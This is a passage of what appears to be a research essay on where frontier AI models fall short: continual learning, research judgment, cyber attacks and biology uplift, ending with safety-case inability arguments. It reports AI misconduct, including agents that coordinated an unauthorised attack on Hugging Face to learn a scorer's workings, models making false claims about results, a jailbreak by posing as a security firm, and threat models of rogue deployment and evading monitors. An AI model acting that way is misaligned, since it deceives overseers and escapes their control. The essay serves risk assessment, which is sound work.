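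The harness doesn't explain the whole rise since March. With similar settings, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so Astra must be much better at the games. Some news reports exaggerated the difference by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

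ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions. It has good reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games, since one of these raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter isn't specific to these games, though, and OpenAI uses the same features in its own products. An attacker would use them too, so the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do.

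Trouble with spatial reasoning may also explain some of the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark, cleared every level. The imitations weren't exact, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected people to stay more efficient. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also don't test lasting improvement, since a player could score 100% on every game without the earlier games making it any better at the later ones.

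### A direct test of learning from experience

To test for lasting improvement, evaluators could give agents ten practice networks from the same fictional company. The machines and flaws differ, but the company names its accounts and stores its passwords the same way in each. One group of agents keeps everything from earlier networks, and another starts afresh each time. Evaluators plot both groups' success at each position in the sequence and change the order between runs, so that they don't mistake an easy network for learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison over sequences of 100 tasks.

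People should work through the same sequence with the same feedback and be allowed to take notes. Evaluators can't erase what a person has learned, so they need a second group who see only the tenth network. If these newcomers succeed on it 30% of the time and the experienced group succeeds 86% of the time, experience has closed 80% of the gap between the newcomers' score and a perfect score.

Next, evaluators remove parts of what the agent has kept, to see where its gain is stored. These success rates are invented.

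| What the agent has on the tenth network | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the first nine | 30% |
| Everything | 70% |
| Everything except its notes | 40% |
| Only its notes | 65% |
| Only notes from an unrelated company | 32% |

The agent gains 40 points from experience and closes 57% of the gap, a smaller share than people close. Most of the gain comes from its notes, since it loses 30 points without them and keeps 35 of the 40 when it has only the notes. Unrelated notes hardly help, so the gain depends on what the notes contain. If the agent's weights also change, evaluators can restore the original weights and leave the notes in place. They should then change the company's conventions and measure how quickly the agent stops relying on the old ones.

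Qin and colleagues ran part of this test on forecasting problems. Each agent started a new session with summaries of its earlier experiments, summaries from unrelated problems, or no summaries. The first solutions from Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with relevant summaries than with unrelated ones, but the agents then took longer to find good solutions, and their final results didn't consistently improve. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

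How well developers can control what an agent learns also depends on where it is stored. They can read or delete the agent's notes, but they can't easily read a change in its weights. An agent that learns during use may also gain an ability it lacked when evaluators tested it.

### Which harms would need continual learning?

An agent needs this ability most when it must keep operating while its surroundings change. An agent that hides in a company's systems for a year would face new software, new passwords and defenders who study its habits. An agent that has escaped its developer's control would face similar changes, with nobody to retrain it. In a break-in that takes an afternoon, the agent only has to work out an unfamiliar network quickly, which is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. When a person misuses a model over several months, the person can do the learning.

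Frozen weights may offer little protection, even against long operations. A criminal group with an open-weight model could fine-tune it every night on records of the day's attacks, a crude version of the process Kokotajlo describes. As Patel points out, copies of a model could also pool what they learn. If a thousand agents each spend a day on a different network and share useful notes, each starts the next day with lessons from a thousand days of work. Together, the agents could improve quickly even if each learns much more slowly than a person.

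## How good is models' judgment where success is hard to check or others oppose them?

A thousand agents can pool their lessons only if each can tell what worked. An agent can easily tell whether an attempted break-in worked, because it either got in or didn't. It is much harder to tell whether a research question was a good choice, or whether a lie worked when nobody has challenged it yet. Such cases require judgment, the ability to choose well before any test can show whether the choice was good.

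### Why training may leave judgment behind

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check. A program can run a model's code against tests thousands of times an hour, but nobody can repeat a three-month research project that many times to see which opening choice works best. Developers can have people or another model rate the choices instead. But if the raters have a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident prose, the model will learn to satisfy it.

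Many tests of ability favour work that is easy to check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR on how its time-horizon tasks differ from real ones: software can score all of them, which reduces the need for value judgments, none involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces may not even agree on whether someone did a task well. A model could therefore improve quickly on the tasks used in training and testing while its judgment hardly changed.

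Models' judgment might still improve as a by-product of learning to design large programs. Design choices often have consequences that appear late, and what a model learns from them may carry over to other work.

Two threats depend heavily on judgment. Automated AI research requires choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them and noticing when an approach has failed. An agent pursuing its own goals while people try to stop it has to guess what they will notice and how they will react. It gets little practice because one mistake may end the attempt, and the feedback it does get can be misleading. If nobody reacts when it steals a password, the defenders may have missed the theft, or they may be watching to see what it does next.

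### What METR found at four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the second threat. It assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), whether they might try to, and whether safeguards would stop them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used them.

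METR assessed the agents using six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of their own use, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent knows and will do.

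METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. This fits the pattern of abilities, because starting a few unauthorised copies is mostly a technical problem, while keeping them running requires outwitting people. But eight tasks can reveal only large weaknesses, and a task like hacking METR's infrastructure requires both technical skill and stealth.

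Under the terms of the exercise, companies could redact their information, and they could withdraw silently at any time before they approved its use. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered poorly supported and of little relevance. These terms and omissions are more likely to make a report too mild than too alarming, so they cast more doubt on the reassuring half of METR's conclusion than on the other half.

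The limits METR found in March may already be out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through a channel nobody had authorised. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but none seems to have appeared by 20 November. In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic alone, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covered public models.

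Hiding from people also requires situational awareness, which means knowing what one is, where one is running and whether anyone is watching. In 2025, Google DeepMind tested whether leading models had enough situational awareness and stealth to get around oversight, and found no concerning level of either. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that testing models before release was becoming harder because models increasingly notice that they are being studied, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A model that recognises a test can't necessarily hide a plan from its developer.

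### Agents that can do the engineering but not the research

The most detailed evidence on research judgment comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had an agent try to answer the central question of a strong research paper that wasn't public yet, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as a conference submission. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

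The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models and how far people can control them. The other was about how a model that predicts from tables of data could detect that its data had changed in kind. For each research question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, credits for running experiments and full web access.

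The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers fixed. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents did worse once their first ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on weak experiments. It then claimed in its paper that no such detector could exist, which the author who graded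 it called "a huge leap".

Both agents could consult AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This internal reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

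Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether the first scaffold had caused the poor results. Sol found a better dataset but also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It used up its budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out different hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

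The AI reviews suggest that models may recognise bad research more reliably than they can improve it. If so, developers could train models' research judgment by using such reviews as a reward, much as they train for programming. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To find out whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, someone would have to give them both.

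The study has other limits. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days for work that had taken people months, though each had to answer only one question from the original paper. They also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

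Poor judgment also may not have been the main thing limiting the agents. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became locked into an early belief. The agents also forgot instructions and misjudged how much they could do in the time available. Evaluators could isolate the effect of judgment by having one of the original authors tell the agent, after each review, whether to continue or start again, without saying how. If the agent's papers improved much more than those of an agent that restarted at random times, poor judgment was holding it back.

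### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Even a single piece of work can have a part that is easy to check and a part that isn't. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project adopts, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have adopted roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

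This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The reasons for rejection ranged from untidy code to not solving the problem.

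METR doesn't claim this shows a fundamental weakness. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at release. The shadow evaluations are stronger evidence of poor judgment, because those agents received repeated feedback and didn't use it well.

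### Can research speed up while judgment lags?

AI companies report large gains from using AI in their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page technical report doesn't mention it. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

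Kwa (2026) examines Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output needn't have risen as much, because coding is only part of research. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

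In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data. In November, METR reached a different conclusion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

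| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | More code isn't equally more research |
| Productivity, as staff estimate it | About 12 times | Quick informal polls about individuals, not the company |
| Pace of benchmark progress, Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 times | Leaves out newer unreleased models |
| Pace of benchmark progress, METR's estimate | 1.9 times | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

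METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index may therefore exaggerate the real gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

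The doubling is compatible with the rejected papers because people still supply most of the judgment. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

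A twelvefold gain for individuals could also shrink to a doubling for the company, because AI doesn't speed up all of the work. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the company works twice as fast overall. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup would then depend on how much of the remaining 45% AI could take over, including decisions about what to study.

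Weak judgment therefore limits full automation more than it limits acceleration. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months, but said it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

### How to test judgment without an answer key

Evaluators can ask experts to rate an agent's work alongside comparable human work, without saying which is which. Their ratings of the human work show how strict and consistent the experts are. Experts in AI research are not very consistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

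More ratings reduce the noise but cost expert time. Suppose each rater independently accepts a good plan with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. To separate the two plans by two standard errors, each needs about

n = 8q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

ratings. That is 6 if raters are right 75% of the time, and 48 if they are right 60% of the time. If a rating takes a day, comparing the two plans costs 12 days of expert work in the first case and 96 in the second. Kirgis and colleagues used graders who knew the questions unusually well, but in-depth grading took days, which is partly why they studied only two papers.

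Evaluators also have to set the number of submissions in advance and report every result. A developer who sends 20 bad papers to conferences, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

A second method is to score the agent's forecasts once the outcomes are known. Before a team chooses between experiments, the agent states how likely each is to work. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

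Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids relying on experts' opinions, but luck still has a large effect. On questions where the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average squared error only 0.01 lower than one who always says 60%. It takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. A model may also be obsolete before a one-year forecast resolves. Evaluators can avoid the wait by asking about finished but unpublished experiments. But research teams rarely try the options they reject, so judging a model's choice between options may require extra experiments. Good forecasts also don't show that an agent can think of a good option.

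The most direct way to test an agent's judgment against resistance is to give it a live opponent. For example, the agent might try to copy a file from a practice network while a human team defends it. Evaluators can score the outcome without expert raters, but it depends on technical skill as well as judgment. To separate the two, they can pair the agent with a human strategist in half the contests. The strategist tells the agent when to act and when to wait but offers no technical help. If the agent succeeds much more often with the strategist, that would suggest poor judgment is the limiting weakness.

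An agent with a true win rate of 60% needs about 100 contests before its record is two standard errors above 50%. If each contest occupies two defenders for a day, that takes 200 person-days of skilled work. The result also depends on who defends. A team that plays repeatedly will learn the agent's habits, and people who know an attack is coming are more alert than staff on an ordinary day. Evaluators can rotate teams and include many days without an attack, but both raise the cost. Using a model as the defender would be much cheaper, but an agent may find another model easier to predict than a person, so beating a model is weak evidence that the agent could outwit people.

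## Which weakness is the limiting one in cyber attacks and in biology?

In cyber attacks, the weakness most likely to limit the best models at the end of 2026 is difficulty hiding from people watching for intruders. Early in the year, models still had trouble keeping a long attack coherent. The evidence in biology is older and more limited. Novices using mid-2025 models rarely completed the laboratory work needed to make a virus, and only some of their difficulties came from a lack of practical skill.

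### Which stages of an attack cost people most

Google DeepMind researchers wanted to find out where AI could help attackers most, so they began with how much effort and money people need to carry out attacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they studied more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, and divided attacks into seven stages.

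Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major past attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
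|---|---|---|
| Building the attack tools (weaponization) | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target (reconnaissance) | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save at any one stage. If AI made tool-building free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same money would pay for about 1.6 attacks instead of one. But a criminal who can't build the tools or hire someone who can would gain much more, because free tools would make the attack possible. The estimates are also rough, since the average cost of the third stage in the table is $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

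To see whether a model could do the laborious work, the researchers gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges that tested avoiding detection and similar skills, 30% of those on writing malware, 11% of those on reconnaissance and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Exploiting flaws was therefore the best candidate for its limiting weakness. The researchers judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

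Some of these failures may have been spurious. The model could enter only 30 commands per challenge, and it often mistyped an option or kept trying small variations of a command that had failed. A higher limit might have let it recover.

### How one weakness faded

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can combine their skills in a full attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so even a failed run shows how far the model got. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

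Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps.

The three complete runs raise that average. They account for 96 of about 220 steps, and the other seven runs averaged only about 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6. Both models may have had trouble with the same part of the attack, which Mythos Preview sometimes got past and could then do the rest. Someone would have to read the transcripts to confirm this.

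AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment, so its attempts didn't test its skill with industrial systems.

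In about three months, difficulty chaining steps together went from stopping every attempt to stopping four in ten. It might have stopped even fewer with a larger token budget, because scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

But the range is easier than many real networks. The model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

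### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

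The network was less secure than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features, and the software lacked the latest updates. Most importantly, the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alarms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

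Other choices probably made the models look weaker than they are. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that AI models have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. Almost all the room for improvement on these tests is now in evasion. Google DeepMind found the reverse with Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, although it used different challenges. A 52% success rate on isolated challenges also doesn't measure how often a model would go unnoticed by a live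 team.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict its perfect record on Zero Energy. The two organisations probably define "hardened" differently, and the router error probably made AISI's network easier to attack than it was designed to be.

The limiting weakness therefore depends on the target. If nobody is watching a network and the model already has access, these results show no obvious weakness that would stop it. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK organisations' networks by themselves. Against a good security team, the most likely limiting weakness is difficulty avoiding detection. AISI could test this by running the same attack with and without a team defending the network. It plans cyber ranges with active monitoring and response. It also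 plans a version of Zero Energy in which the attack can start outside the network, which would also test whether models can get in.

### What held in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a group the company considers state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

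The group got around Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude's false claims about its results were more of an obstacle, and Anthropic said they stood in the way of a fully autonomous attack. But the group had people who could check those claims. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work and the AI does the rest almost instantly, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. So unreliability limited the model's autonomy much more than it limited the harm.

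The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts. Monitoring ended the campaign but didn't prevent those break-ins. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with no human attacker involved. The attack began while OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, whose main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

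This attack happened even though the agents were isolated and had no human direction. People detected it too late to prevent the break-in. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. These events fit METR's judgment from earlier in the year that agents could start a rogue deployment but not hide a large one from an active investigation, but the support is weak because the agents may not have tried hard to hide. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, so the attack didn't require the model that OpenAI later rated most dangerous.

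OpenAI's ratings also show a barrier falling. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws by itself or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

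The model's need for a skilled person to guide it was supposed to limit the harm it could do. By OpenAI's assessment, that barrier lasted about seven months after the first High rating. But that rating was a precaution, so seven months is the time between two decisions, and the underlying ability may have taken longer or shorter to develop.

OpenAI's safeguards and limits on access are now the main protection against misuse of Astra's full abilities. They won't apply to other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Based on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Haigh estimates that these models are four to six months behind the leading ones and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

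### A laboratory trial with novices

Software attacks can take place entirely on computers, but someone who wants a biological weapon has to make it from physical materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

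The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues told the participants what result to achieve but not how. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

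| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The models didn't noticeably help people complete the whole sequence, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish. If the true rate were 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that models doubled it.

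Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The plausible effects range from a moderate hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times, so multiplying the typical-task gain across the three core tasks would overstate the effect.

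People with language models also got further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This matters for judging risk because someone who comes close in eight weeks might succeed with more time.

### Was practical skill the barrier?

Biologists learn much of their craft by watching and practising. If what novices lack is this hands-on skill, the barrier is outside the model, and better text alone may do little to remove it. The trial gives this explanation some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows a technique that is hard to describe.

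But the results for individual tasks don't fit it well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group still succeeded, and language models seemed to help most with this task.

Assembling DNA went much worse. It depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This weakness was in the models, so better models could remove it. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released after the trial make fewer such errors.

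The novices may also have been unable to recognise bad advice, which could explain why the models' high scores on written tests didn't lead to success in the laboratory. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. But experts write the questions on such tests in precise technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice over several weeks. In the trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

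Researchers could separate these explanations by supplying one part at a time, as in the earlier example of an agent with a plan and a memory aid. One group would get correct technical answers, a second would get an experienced technician to correct their technique, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. If correct answers helped much more than the technician did, better models would probably remove the main obstacle.

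Any such trial needs a comparison group, because a novice who succeeds with a language model might have succeeded without one. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of reach. That may be true of some tasks, but most of Hong and colleagues' internet group grew cells successfully without a language model.

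The trial also left out some barriers that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, treated the tasks separately and simplified some of them. But a determined group could spend more than eight weeks on the work and practise using the models.

The results are now old by AI standards. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. AISI could retest cyber models within weeks, but biology trials have to wait for cells to grow. Hong and colleagues also published their results six months after the last session, so a barrier in biology could disappear well before anyone measured the change.

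### Known weapons and new ones

The limiting weakness is different for people who already have a laboratory and the skill to use it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

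Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its published account of the models' abilities and risks, made a similar distinction. It warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. This doesn't contradict the novice trial, because well-resourced groups would use newer models than the novices did and have much of what the novices lacked. They can hire people who know how to do the laboratory work and can recognise a wrong answer.

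For such a group, the model's most plausible remaining weakness is a lack of the original insight needed to design something new. This offers limited protection, because known weapons can also kill many people. Anthropic's assessment also applies to a particular model, and the company has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi recommends in *AI #195* for the hardest and most complex work.

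## When does failing a test show that a model is safe?

When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its CB-2 threshold, it made a claim about what the model can't do. Failed tests support such a claim only as part of an inability argument, which has roughly five premises:

1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The test measures that ability.
3. The evaluators tried hard enough to bring the ability out.
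4. The model failed by a wide margin.
5. Nothing will soon change the result.

This list condenses one by Clymer and colleagues, who add that the testers must be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. An inability argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

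The conclusion is less certain than any single premise because all five have to hold. If the premises are independent and a developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true.

### An inability argument for cyber attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a full argument might look like. One of its claims is that a model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators would first measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on a set of hacking challenges without the model. The claim fails if the model brings non-experts up to the apprentices' level.

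Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest harmful scenarios, assuming that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That assumption is risky because models' abilities are uneven. Their template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim may be false. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly.

Another problem is that the harm may not require the ability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing a test is reassuring only if passing it is necessary to cause the harm. Specialists can check this for known methods of attack, but checking it is much harder for an AI system acting alone, which may find a method that no human would think of.

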